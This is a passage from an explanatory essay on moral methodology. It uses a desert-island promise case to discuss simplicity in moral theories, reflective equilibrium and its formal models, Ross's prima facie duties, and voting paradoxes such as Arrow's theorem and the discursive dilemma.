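A moral realist can also reply that people may value things that are not really good, so the moral truth could be simpler than human psychology. An anti-realist would find it harder to make this reply, because they have only people's attitudes to work from.

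### The choice of language

A rule's length depends on the language it is stated in. Suppose someone coins the word "islefaith" for keeping every promise except secret ones made to dying men on small islands. The rule "Practise islefaith" is then shorter than "Keep your promises".

Williamson acknowledges a mathematical version of this problem. A suitable code can pack all of a theory's adjustable numbers into one, however many there are, so counting them is only a rough guide to the theory's flexibility. A wave with three adjustable numbers can fit points that lie on a cubic curve, which has four, if the wave's peaks are close enough together. No scientist would choose the wave without a reason to expect one.

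The invented example depends heavily on the assumption that a principle takes 10 bits to state. With 20 cases, the three principles would have the lower total if each took less than about 4.3 bits. With 100 cases, the single principle would have the lower total if each principle took more than about 33 bits. Mathematicians have proved that the shortest descriptions of the same data in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, however much data there is. But that amount could easily be larger than every total in the table, so the theorem helps little with a few dozen moral cases.

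A more useful rule is to state moral theories in words that people already need for other purposes. People use "promise" in law, business and friendship, whereas "islefaith" was invented only to protect one verdict. The rule excludes blatant cheating but leaves room for disagreement. For instance, a utilitarian may treat well-being as one basic concept, while her critic regards it as a long list under a single name.

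### Evidence or convenience

Zhao's argument about coincidence gives realists a reason to think a simple theory is more likely to be true. Anti-realists who deny that there is a moral truth for the theory to match can't use it. Zhao's use of "realist" includes people who think moral truths depend on our attitudes, so the problem is mainly for non-cognitivists such as Smart. Some of them might try to reproduce the argument by treating moral attitudes as degrees of confidence, but disapproval seems to vary only in strength, which reflects how wrong an act seems, not how sure someone is that it is wrong.

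An anti-realist might value simple theories because they are convenient. Zhao replies that people judge most everyday cases without effort, while a simple theory like utilitarianism can require long calculations. Appealing to convenience also doesn't settle how many firm convictions one should give up for it.

Despite his doubts about addition, Kagan gives a moral reason for preferring simplicity. He rejects "dangling" distinctions, which supposedly matter morally but are not explained by anything more general, such as a slaveholder's distinction between skin colours. Zhao objects that most people, even after reflection, think it matters whether someone is a friend or a stranger, and do not feel that this needs a deeper explanation. Kagan himself admits that every chain of explanation has to stop somewhere.

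The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who was not a realist, gave a more personal reason. He wanted general principles to guide him because he wished to be "whole and interconnected" as a person. This is hard to object to as a way of running one's own life, but Zhao thinks it would be wrongly self-assertive to condemn other people based on a taste they do not share.

These replies are fairly convincing, but part of the overfitting argument still applies if there is no moral truth. An anti-realist's reactions can depend on the order in which she considers cases, and there is a fact about which reactions she would keep after considering them in every order. A simple rule may predict those settled reactions better than a rule that fits everything she feels today. If so, simplicity is evidence about her own attitudes and not just a convenience. But it would not entitle Smart to overrule a feeling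 about promises that stayed the same however he approached the case.

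## Reflective equilibrium: adjusting judgements and principles to each other

Reflective equilibrium is a method of adjusting moral principles and judgements about cases to each other until they agree. Someone who always lets a simple principle overrule her judgements may give up true ones, but if she never does, she will keep her mistaken ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and philosophers who test a principle against examples are usually following it, whether or not they use the name.

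### From Goodman to Rawls

Nelson Goodman described the idea in 1955, in a discussion of logic. He thought that we justify a rule of inference by showing that it fits the inferences we accept, and justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules. When a rule and an inference conflict, we give up whichever we are less willing to keep.

John Rawls applied this to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and made the name famous. His version has roughly four steps:

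1. Collect considered judgements, and discard any that one makes hesitantly.
2. Look for principles that fit these judgements, explain them and extend to new cases.
3. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, revise one or the other.
4. Repeat until they agree, and start again if a new case or argument upsets the agreement.

The judgements can be about a single promise or about morality as a whole, and no type automatically takes priority. Rawls would therefore reject both Nye's rule that a conflicting case never counts against a principle and Peter Singer's proposal to set aside all particular judgements.

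The first step, discarding judgements held with little confidence, may discard too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry imagines someone with far-right convictions who also feels a faint pull towards equality. If he follows this step, he loses the judgements most likely to change his mind.

### A round on the island

Suppose the survivor starts with four considered judgements: he should send the gold to the jockey club, a promise to sink it at sea would hardly bind him, a promise to give it to the dead man's daughter would bind him strongly, and he may miss a trivial appointment to help accident victims.

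He first tries the principle "keep every promise", which conflicts with his judgements about the sea and the accident. Smart's principle of doing the most good fits those two judgements but conflicts with his judgement about the jockey club. He then tries a third principle, that a promise binds more strongly the more somebody would lose if he broke it, and that a greater need can outweigh the promise. This fits his judgements about the sea, the daughter and the accident. But the jockey club never expected the money, so the principle favours giving it to the hospital, which conflicts with his judgement.

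He can now give up his judgement about the jockey club, or he can change the principle so that the dead man himself counts as losing something when his wishes go unfulfilled. If he changes the principle, a promise to sink the gold would also bind him, provided the man really cared about it. He may find this acceptable, because he had been imagining the request as a whim. Both ways of restoring agreement seem reasonable, and the four steps don't determine which he should choose.

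### Narrow and wide equilibrium

So far the survivor has reached at most a narrow equilibrium, in which a person matches principles to the judgements she started with and changes those judgements only a little. Rawls was more interested in wide equilibrium, in which a person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about subjects such as psychology, personal identity and the purpose of morality. Wide equilibrium can also include devices for choosing principles, such as Rawls's "original position", in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their place in society.

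Rawls acknowledged that nobody could consider every relevant argument. He compared his own theory with a few familiar rivals and claimed only to have moved closer to the ideal. The survivor might widen his search by asking whether anyone can wrong the dead, what people gain from being able to rely on promises, and how the order in which he considers cases affects his judgements.

Background theories add nothing if they only repeat the judgements they are supposed to support. Norman Daniels therefore proposed an independence constraint, which requires background theories to support a principle on grounds at least partly independent of the judgements that the principle already fits. If the survivor's only reason for believing that the dead can be wronged is that he is sure he must keep this promise, he cannot cite that belief as a further reason for a principle about promises to the dead. But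 he can cite it if he has another reason for it, for example that spreading lies about a dead woman seems to wrong her.

Michael DePaul considers the constraint superfluous because anyone who invents background beliefs to suit her judgements is not following the method. But people can also reason in a circle without noticing, and the constraint gives them something to check. DePaul also thinks that considering enough cases would expose a principle that fits the first few only by accident. This is a useful check too, but it would not expose a prejudice that affects the judgements about every case.

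### A formal model

These descriptions leave open how much fit with her judgements a person should give up for a simpler theory, and how far she may move from her initial judgements. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) answers both questions with formulas that a computer can apply.

Their model starts from a fixed list of sentences about a topic, with their negations and the logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. She never accepts both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments can contradict each other in less obvious ways. Her theory is a consistent set of principles drawn from the same list. The theory's content is everything that follows from those principles, including the principles themselves.

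Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, describe how well she is doing. The first, account, measures how well her theory fits her current commitments:

A = 1 − (a / N)²

Here *N* is the number of sentences, counting a sentence and its negation as one. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to *a*, and each consequence of the theory on which she has no commitment adds 0.3.

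Systematicity rewards a theory for having few principles and many consequences:

S = 1 − ((p − 1) / c)²

Here *p* is the number of principles and *c* is the number of sentences in the theory's content. A theory with no principles scores 0.

Faithfulness measures how far she has stayed with her initial commitments:

F = 1 − (f / N)²

Here *f* is the number of initial commitments that she has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost her nothing.

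Her overall score, which Beisbart and colleagues call achievement, is a weighted sum:

Z = w₁A + w₂S + w₃F

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

To improve her score, she alternates between two steps. She first holds her commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest *Z*, then holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest *Z*. If several options tie for best, she keeps what she has if it is among them, and otherwise picks one of them at random. She stops when neither step changes anything. She always stops eventually, because every change raises the score and there are only finitely many combinations.

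Beisbart and colleagues say that a person has reached a full equilibrium if her commitments exactly match the content of her theory and no other combination of theory and commitments scores higher.

### A worked example

The main example has seven sentences. One can think of s₁ and s₂ as rival principles and the other five as verdicts on cases, though Beisbart and colleagues leave them abstract. s₁ implies s₃, s₄, s₅ and the negation of s₆. s₂ implies s₅, s₆, s₇ and the negation of s₄, so the two principles contradict each other.

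A person starts by accepting s₃, s₄, s₅, s₆ and s₇. Each principle fits three of these commitments, contradicts one and has no bearing on the fifth. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The table follows the published steps, with scores calculated from the formulas.

| Step | What she changes | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts s₂ and s₃ as principles | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
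| 2 | Accepts everything they imply, and so rejects s₄ | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| 3 | Drops s₃ as a principle | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| 4 | Drops s₃ as a commitment | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

In the first step, the theory contradicts her commitment to s₄, which adds 1 to *a*. She has no commitment about s₁ or s₂ yet, which adds another 0.6. Account is therefore 1 − (1.6/7)², or about 0.948. If she had adopted s₂ alone, account would have been only 0.862 and her overall score 0.952, so at this stage it is worth adding a principle just to cover s₃.

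After the second step, dropping s₃ as a principle raises systematicity by 1/49 and lowers account by 1/49. Systematicity has the larger weight, so her total score rises. She then has a commitment that her theory doesn't support, and giving it up improves her score slightly. Two more turns change nothing, so she has reached a full equilibrium with s₂ as her only principle.

The outcome depends on the weights. The first row of the next table gives the published weights, and the other two rows apply the same procedure with different ones. Where two theories tie in the first step, the table continues with the theory containing s₂.

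| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Final principles | Final view of s₃ | Final view of s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | s₂ | None | Rejects it |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | s₂ and s₃ | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 | s₂ and s₃ | Accepts it | Accepts it |

With the weights in the second row, she stops at a score of 0.991, although adopting s₂ alone and dropping s₃ would give her 0.992. She can't reach the higher score because she would have to change her theory and her commitments at the same time, and the procedure changes only one at a time. The weights in the third row give a worse result. Her initial commitments were consistent, but she ends up accepting both s₂ and s₄, which contradict each other, because faithfulness now has so much weight that she will not give up s₄.

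### How well the procedure works

Beisbart and colleagues tested the procedure on two sets of 500 simulations. In the first, they kept the published weights and the seven sentences but chose the initial commitments at random. The procedure reached the highest possible score in 95% of runs, and 75% of those were full equilibria. In the second, they used the initial commitments from their four examples and chose the weights at random. The figures fell to 88% and 65%.

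So the procedure usually finds a state that the formulas rate as best. It can also remove contradictions. In another example, a person starts by accepting s₂, s₃, s₄ and s₅, although s₂ implies that s₄ is false. She ends up rejecting s₂ and adopting s₁, which explains s₃, s₄ and s₅. But the simulations can't show that the best-rated state is morally better, because the sentences have no moral content.

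These success rates may not hold for other versions of the model. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared the original with three variants over a wide range of settings. They drew no general conclusion about how well the variants perform, because the results depended so heavily on details such as the weights and the number of sentences.

One finding, about the linear variants of the model, is easier to generalize. The original model squares the number of mismatches, so each further mismatch adds a larger penalty than the last, while in the linear variants every mismatch adds the same penalty. According to *Summary*, the closing chapter of the same report, the best states in these variants always have a perfect fit between theory and commitments if account has more weight than faithfulness. This makes sense, because giving up a commitment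 that doesn't fit then always gains more in account than it loses in faithfulness.

Oddly, the measure of systematicity also gives a perfect score of 1 to any theory with a single principle, even if nothing else follows from it. A person who abandoned every opinion except s₃, and adopted s₃ as her theory, would have perfect account and systematicity, and only faithfulness would count against the change. Freivogel and Cacean acknowledge that the measure has shortcomings and consider alternatives.

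The model also treats all commitments as equally firm, whereas a real person is surer that torture is wrong than that a promise binds after a death. Beisbart and colleagues think they could easily add such differences. The model mainly represents narrow equilibrium, although one can build background theories into the logical relations between sentences.

### Bad judgements at the start

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgement is that we ought to kill people at random. She may be calm, well informed about other matters, and have nothing to gain. If her other beliefs fit this one, a monstrous theory seems to meet the method's standard. Richard Brandt similarly worried that confidence in a moral belief does not make it credible, so a set of beliefs in equilibrium might be no more than a coherent fiction.

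In the formal model, if a person's initial commitments are exactly the content of a single principle, she scores 1 on all three measures, whatever the principle is. The procedure therefore gives her no reason to change anything.

Most defenders of the method refuse to exclude unjustified judgements from the start, because deciding which judgements are unjustified takes moral and epistemological standards, which they think people should test along with everything else. They also point out that in wide equilibrium, someone who favours random killing would have to face every relevant argument against it. This would probably sway most people, since hardly anyone's opinions all follow from one terrible principle. Nye's aristocrat, for instance, already found it plausible that what matters about a beating is how much it hurts.

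But a determined enough believer could hear all the arguments and reject them. T. M. Scanlon replies that searching conscientiously for equilibrium does not by itself justify a person in accepting the principles she reaches. We can still examine where she started and what she did along the way. This seems right, but it means reaching equilibrium is not enough to justify a moral view. At least some of the starting judgements must deserve trust, as Huemer's argument about intuitions would allow.

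### Conservatism

Critics such as Brandt also complain that the method is too conservative, because it tidies up the opinions people already have. This fairly describes narrow equilibrium. Wide equilibrium allows larger changes, and Rawls explicitly left room for a radical shift in a person's sense of justice. He treated even convictions such as the wrongness of religious intolerance as only provisional fixed points. DePaul goes further and gives initial judgements no special standing, so someone could read Marx or Nietzsche and come to reject most of her earlier beliefs.

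Catherine Elgin takes a position in between. She thinks initial judgements can be overturned but should have a presumption in their favour. Otherwise, a person could make her beliefs cohere by ignoring whatever doesn't fit, as the person who believes only s₃ has done.

Beisbart and colleagues argue that whether the method is too conservative depends on how much weight faithfulness gets. This makes the dispute more precise but doesn't settle it, because someone still has to choose the weight. They consider three possibilities: the method itself requires particular weights, the weights vary with the topic, or each person may choose her own. If each person may choose, a bigot could give faithfulness enough weight to protect his prejudices.

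A defender of wide equilibrium can incorporate many criticisms by treating them as background theories. If evolution or the order in which cases are presented has distorted some judgements, a person can learn this from psychology and correct for it. Peter Singer thinks that a method which can absorb every objection is "close to vacuous". Scanlon largely accepts the charge but thinks it is less damaging than it seems, since a person using the method still may not declare one class of judgements justified, or leave one out, before the process begins. That restriction is real, but it doesn't tell the survivor what to do when his principle conflicts with his judgement about the jockey club.

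### More than one equilibrium

In the worked example, the person could just as well have adopted s₁ and s₇ in the first step. She would then have ended with s₁ as her only principle. This equilibrium has the same score as the other, but the two agree only about s₅ and contradict each other about s₁, s₂, s₄ and s₆. So the same initial commitments and weights can lead a person to either of two incompatible conclusions, depending on chance.

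In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) asked whether several people would reach the same equilibrium. Their model describes each case by a row of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the largest share of features on which another case can differ from the central one and still be covered. Simulated people consider one case at a time, and some cases come with an intuition. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, a person can ignore the intuition, move the central case, change the tolerance or postpone the decision.

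People can come to differ by adjusting the same principle to the same judgement in different ways. Suppose that the relevant features of a promise are whether the promiser made it explicitly, whether he made it freely, whether the recipient is still alive, and whether anyone would find out if he broke it. Two survivors start with the same principle. Its central case is a promise for which all four answers are "yes", and it covers any promise that differs from that case in at most one feature. The island promise differs in two, because the recipient is dead and nobody would find out, but both men feel that it is binding. One changes his central case so that the recipient is dead, and the other changes his so that nobody would find out. Both principles now cover the island promise. But if a man freely makes an unspoken promise to a living friend, and nobody would find out if he broke it, only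 the second principle covers it.

With five features there are 128 possible equilibria, not counting accepting or rejecting every case, so two people who picked at random would agree less than 1% of the time. Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten, varying how much the members had in common, including their starting principle, their intuitions, the order of cases and their ways of handling conflicts. Members tended to diverge unless they shared a great deal, and could diverge even then. Shared intuitions that clustered around a single necessary feature made agreement more likely but did not guarantee it.

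Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that real people would find it even harder to agree, because the model makes it easy for each person to reach an equilibrium. But one simplification may make agreement harder in the model. Simulated people never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it, although Rawls's method lets people do so, and an early choice therefore limits all their later ones. The simulated people also never communicate, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities agree largely because their members talk to each other.

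Some philosophers have asked other people for their judgements. For a study of disadvantage, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their theory in response. Such interviews give philosophers judgements that their own theory has not already shaped, although they still decide what to do with them.

Scanlon advises people who have reached different equilibria to look for where they diverged. They may have started with different judgements or considered different principles, and one of them may now see a mistake. If neither does, he thinks both views may be equally justified. He calls this pluralism rather than relativism, since it can be an objective fact that two views are equally well supported.

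In the island case, it is easy to see where the two survivors disagree. One counts the dead man's disappointed wishes as a loss, while the other counts only losses to the living. They can argue about whether a man can lose anything after his death. If neither persuades the other, Scanlon's pluralism allows each to keep his own view, but they still have to settle what to do with the one hoard of gold.

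## Keeping several basic rules and letting them vote

Each of the two survivors adjusted a single principle until it fitted his judgements. A moral pluralist would not expect one principle to be enough, because moral pluralism is the view that there are several basic moral principles or values and no single one beneath them. On this view, the promise is a reason to send the gold to the jockey club, the patients' need is a reason to send it to the hospital, and neither reason can be reduced to the other. The survivor then needs a way to decide between the two reasons.

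### Ross's duties

The best-known pluralist list comes from *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross called its items prima facie duties, each of which settles what to do unless a weightier one opposes it. He did not claim the list was complete.

| Duty | What it rests on | On the island |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | A promise, including the implicit promise not to lie | Send the gold to the club, and don't lie about it |
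| Reparation | A wrong one has done | Matters only if the survivor had wronged the dying man |
| Gratitude | Services others have done for one | Another reason to keep the promise, if the man had helped him |
| Justice | Happiness that people have out of proportion to their merit | Unclear without knowing who deserves what |
| Beneficence | Being able to make others better off | Give the gold to the hospital |
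| Self-improvement | Being able to improve one's own character or mind | Perhaps keep the promise, to protect a good habit |
| Non-maleficence | Being able to injure others | Little, unless a broken promise can injure the dead |

Ross's principle is that an act tends to be right in so far as it keeps a promise, whereas an absolute rule would require people always to keep their promises. If someone rightly breaks a promise to relieve distress, the act still tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise, but its other features matter more. Two such principles can favour incompatible acts without contradicting each other, unlike two absolute rules that require incompatible acts.

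Ross used a numerical example to argue that fidelity is not just a form of beneficence. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, who was promised nothing. Ross thought such a small gain would not justify breaking the promise. A utilitarian may reply that keeping it also strengthens general trust by *x*, and breaking it weakens trust by *y*, so keeping it has better results. Ross then raised B's benefit to 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*. Breaking the promise now produces *z* more good overall, so the utilitarian has to break it, however small *z* is.

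In a later lecture, *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, Ross discussed a case very like Smart's. A dying man entrusts property to someone who privately promises to pass it to a third person, who knows nothing about it. Ross thought honest people would consider breaking this promise "an outrageous breach of trust", even if somebody else could make better use of the property. His theory still allows a great enough need to outweigh such a promise.

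He also thought that most promises have unstated conditions. If a man promises to lend the vicar his piano for a concert and the concert is cancelled, he need not send the piano. But a condition counts only if both people would have accepted it when the promise was made. So the survivor should ask whether the dying man would have agreed to "unless a hospital needs the money more". He probably would not have if he cared about the club.

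### Why Ross offers no formula

Ross compared judging between conflicting duties to judging a poem, which may be beautiful in some respects and not in others. Nobody deduces a poem's overall beauty from a list of its merits and faults. The lecture slides *Ross' Theory of Prima Facie Duties* quote his statement that there are "no general rules" for comparing the strength of duties, and a saying he took from Aristotle, "The decision rests with perception."

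He did accept some rough generalizations. For instance, he thought non-maleficence is normally stronger than beneficence, so we should not steal from one person to give alms to another.

W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, a utilitarian critic, complained that nobody could ever correct a person who reasoned like this. If she puts a debt before a gift today and a gift before a debt tomorrow, she can always say that the gift seemed the stronger duty the second time. Ross replied that this is not inconsistent when the circumstances differ. Even a utilitarian may approve of one act that helps A and harms B, and condemn another that helps A just as much but harms B more. This reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't explain how to tell when a verdict is mistaken.

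Ross came closer to an explanation later in the same lecture. He suggested that providing a promised benefit is *n* times as binding as providing the same benefit without having promised it, where *n* is always greater than 1 and is much greater when the promise is very explicit. Suppose the gold would do 100 units of good at the club and 250 at the hospital. The survivor should keep his word if *n* is 3, because the promised benefit then counts as 300, but not if *n* is 2, because it then counts as only 200.

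Ross thought that nobody could give *n* a very definite value, but the survivor can use even a rough range to check his judgment. If he would break an equally solemn promise to do twice as much good, he is treating *n* as less than 2, and he cannot consistently insist on keeping this one.

The multiplication has an awkward result when keeping a promise does no good, since *n* times zero is zero. *ROSS, William David (1877-1971)* describes an example from Oliver Johnson, in which a man who does not believe in an afterlife promises a dying friend that he will have the friend's body cremated instead of buried. Johnson argued that Ross's view, which ties the rightness of such promises to producing some good, conflicts with common sense. Ross could answer, as he says elsewhere in the lecture, that the strength of a promise depends partly on how much the service mattered to the person who received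 the promise. The friend's wish would then count even though he will never know whether it was carried out. But this makes it harder to think of the promise as a multiplier of some good that the act produces.

### Four ways to resolve a conflict

Doctors often use a shorter list. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress propose four principles: respect for autonomy, meaning the patient's own informed choices; non-maleficence, or avoiding harm; beneficence, or doing good; and justice, which includes the fair distribution of care. Like Ross, they treat each principle as binding unless something outweighs it, and give none automatic priority. Suppose an adult who fully understands the risks refuses, for religious reasons, a blood transfusion that would save her life. Respect for autonomy favours accepting her refusal, but beneficence favours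 giving her the blood.

Beauchamp and Childress rely mainly on judgement to settle such conflicts, within some limits. They advise making the principles more specific, for example by adopting the rule that doctors should accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment. They also say that doctors should infringe a principle only if there is no better alternative, and then as little as possible.

Without such limits, judgement can amount to just announcing an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens a faculty of intuition that delivers the overall verdict to a deus ex machina, a plot device that ends a story without explaining anything. It suggests that people can do better by comparing a hard case with settled ones, which is called casuistry. For instance, one might ask whether a surrogate-motherhood contract is more like hiring a babysitter or paying for sex. In the transfusion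 case, a doctor could ask whether the patient is more like someone who declines risky surgery or someone who pulls out a drip while delirious. The patient seems much more like the first. Casuistry works less well where people disagree about which cases are settled.

A fixed order of priority needs less judgement. If autonomy always comes first, the doctor accepts the refusal without weighing the other rules. But the same order would stop a doctor from detaining a patient with a deadly infection who insisted on going to a crowded theatre.

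Numerical weights avoid this problem, because a large danger to other people can outweigh a small restriction on one patient. But nobody knows how many units of health are worth one unit of autonomy, and if Kagan is right, the weight of one factor may depend on which others are present.

A vote requires much less information, because one only has to know which option each principle favours. Suppose that in the transfusion case, forcing treatment on the patient would injure her. Autonomy and non-maleficence then favour accepting her refusal, beneficence favours the transfusion, and justice favours neither, so the refusal wins by two votes to one. Majority voting is easy to follow when there are two options, but it can fail when there are three.

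### A majority cycle

A person lets her basic rules vote by ranking the options under each rule as if it were the only one that mattered, and then combining the rankings.

Suppose the dead man had a rich daughter who paid for the search that found the survivor, and that the hospital nursed the survivor back to health. He now considers the daughter as a third possible recipient of the gold, alongside the club and the hospital. The club ranks first on fidelity and the daughter second, since her father at least cared about her. The hospital ranks first on beneficence and the daughter last, because she is already rich. The survivor owes the daughter the most gratitude, the hospital some, and the club none.

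| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Club | Daughter | Hospital |
| Beneficence | Hospital | Club | Daughter |
| Gratitude | Daughter | Hospital | Club |

The club beats the daughter, the daughter beats the hospital, and the hospital beats the club, each by two votes to one. Every rule ranks the options consistently, but the majorities form a cycle. Chapman points out in *Rational Choice and Categorical Reason* that whatever a person with such a cycle chooses, she prefers another option by her own criteria.

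The survivor could compare two options and then compare the winner with the third, but the result would depend on which pair he compared first. If he starts with the club and the daughter, he chooses the hospital. If he starts with the daughter and the hospital, he chooses the club, and if he starts with the hospital and the club, he chooses the daughter. This is worse than the order effects in the trolley experiments, because he would get a different answer each time even if he followed the procedure correctly.

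### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that problems of this kind are not limited to majority voting. His theorem is about combining the rankings of a society's members into a single ranking for the whole society. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied it to scientists who choose between theories, treating criteria such as simplicity and accuracy as the voters. Arrow's four conditions can be translated for moral rules in the same way:

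- **Unrestricted domain.** The procedure gives an overall ranking however the rules rank the options.
- **Weak Pareto.** If every rule ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of two options depends only on how the rules rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single rule gets its way in every comparison where it favours one option.

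An overall ranking may contain ties but not cycles. Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no procedure can meet all four conditions. Majority voting fails because it sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking. A fixed order of priority always produces a ranking, but it makes the first rule a dictator, because the other rules only break its ties. Some voting methods, such as the Borda count, violate independence instead.

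The theorem doesn't apply to the survivor's original choice, because it has only two options. But he could easily add others, such as dividing the gold or giving it to another charity. Looking only for the best option, instead of a full ranking, doesn't help much either. Okasha notes that similar impossibility results hold given some reasonable requirements for how the best option is chosen.

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that the theorem does not carry over so easily from people to moral values. A voter can change her mind about the same candidates, so an election has to allow for any ranking. But the ranking of the club, the hospital and the daughter by fidelity cannot change unless the facts about them do. Unrestricted domain would require a procedure to handle other fidelity rankings of the same options, even though those rankings could never occur.

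This is a good objection to one of Arrow's conditions, but it does not remove the survivor's cycle, which needs only one ranking from each rule. Anyone who uses the same procedure in many cases will also meet many different patterns of rankings. In a related, ongoing debate about science, Okasha's *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* defends his use of the theorem against Michael Morreau and Jacob Stegenga.

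### How strongly each rule favours an option

A ranking shows that fidelity puts the club above the daughter, but not by how much, or how a loss under fidelity compares with a gain under beneficence. Arrow's theorem depends on leaving out this information. Okasha prefers to avoid the theorem's result by including it, an approach he takes from the economist Amartya Sen.

Suppose the survivor can score each option under each rule on a common scale. The scores below are invented, but they match the rankings that produced the cycle.

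| Option | Fidelity | Beneficence | Gratitude | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club | 9 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Hospital | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Daughter | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Adding up the scores removes the cycle, and the club narrowly wins. If the hospital could do enough good to score 10 under beneficence instead of 8, it would win by 12 to 11. This method also meets the new form of the independence condition, because the order of any two options depends only on their own scores.

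The result depends on all the rules sharing a common scale. If the survivor multiplies every score for gratitude by five, the ranking under that rule stays the same, and so do the relative sizes of the gaps. But the totals become 11 for the club, 18 for the hospital and 19 for the daughter. So besides knowing that gratitude favours the daughter only slightly over the hospital, he must know how much that slight difference counts against differences under the other rules. Ross could find no general rule for this kind of comparison.

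But he may not need exact numbers. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, proposes using grades in the scientific version of the problem. Someone comparing moral rules could similarly grade each option as a serious breach, a minor breach or no breach of each rule. Grades convey more than a ranking, though they still require serious breaches of different rules to be roughly comparable.

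### Agreeing on the reasons but not on the verdict

Voting can produce a contradiction even with only two options, if people vote on the reasons as well as the verdict. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose three survivors heard the promise and have to decide together what to do with the gold. They agree that they should keep the promise if and only if two claims are true: that a promise still binds after the person who received it has died, and that a promise like this, if it binds, outweighs the good the hospital could do.

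| Voter | The promise binds | It would outweigh the good at stake | They should keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each claim, and everyone agrees that the two claims together mean they should keep the promise. Yet a majority thinks they should not keep it. The group has contradicted itself, although no individual has. In an example from List and Pettit, three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the equipment would work and that they could bear the loss of pay. But each employee rejects one of these claims, so all three vote against buying the equipment.

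If the survivors vote only on the two claims and accept what follows, they send the gold to the club. If they vote only on the conclusion, they may give it to the hospital. Voting on the claims gives them reasons they can state as a group, but it commits them to an act that two of the three think wrong. They might also disagree about which questions to start from. Someone who is sure that they should not keep the promise, and who accepts that it binds them, could infer that it doesn't outweigh the hospital's need.

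List and Pettit proved that changing the size of the majority does not fully solve the problem. No procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual opinions, treat all voters alike, treat all claims alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements that includes everything those judgements imply. They show that a high enough threshold prevents contradictions. With three claims, each would need support from more than two-thirds of the voters, which in a group of three means all of them. But then the survivors would neither accept nor reject any claim, so the gold would stay where it is.

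List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, compare their theorem with results about combining preferences, including Arrow's. Here too, some of the trouble comes from discarding information. If the three survivors are certain of their answers, averaging them gives a probability of two-thirds to each claim and one-third to both being true. Those figures are consistent, and the contradiction appears only when the group turns each one into a yes or a no. But the survivors still need a rule for deciding what to do with the gold when there is a one-third chance that they ought to keep the promise.

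### Stakes and the number of votes

A simple vote does not reflect how much is at stake for each rule. In the transfusion case, the refusal won by two votes to one. It would win by the same margin if the patient were refusing a vitamin injection that would do her slightly more good than harm, although far less would depend on the decision. Two rules that barely favour an option can also outvote one that strongly opposes it.

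Ross's standard avoids this. According to a passage quoted in *Ross' Theory of Prima Facie Duties*, the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. Several weak duties can therefore outweigh a strong one, but only if their combined strength is great enough. Under the rule in Markosian's *Rossian Minimalism*, an act is right if it satisfies a prima facie duty and no alternative satisfies a more stringent one. This stops weak duties from outvoting a strong one, but it also stops them from adding up. If fidelity favours the club with a strength of 9, and beneficence and gratitude favour the hospital with strengths of 8 and 7, Markosian's rule selects the club, while Ross's balance selects the hospital if strengths simply add. It is hard to see why the survivor should ignore gratitude because fidelity is slightly stronger than either of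 the other duties.

The reasonable answer to the objection about stakes is therefore to consider the strength of each duty whenever one knows something about it. People can often tell that one duty is trivial and another is urgent, even if they could not give either a number. A vote makes most sense when the stakes seem roughly equal or when a person has no idea how to compare them.

The result of a vote also depends on how one divides the rules. In the original island case, fidelity favours the club and beneficence favours the hospital, so the vote is tied. If the survivor replaces beneficence with two rules, "relieve pain" and "prolong life", the hospital wins by two to one. If he instead divides fidelity into "keep promises" and "don't deceive people", the club wins. As 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross’s Ethics of “Prima Facie” Duties* (2023) explains, Ross later shortened his own list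 to five main duties by treating justice and self-improvement as parts of beneficence.

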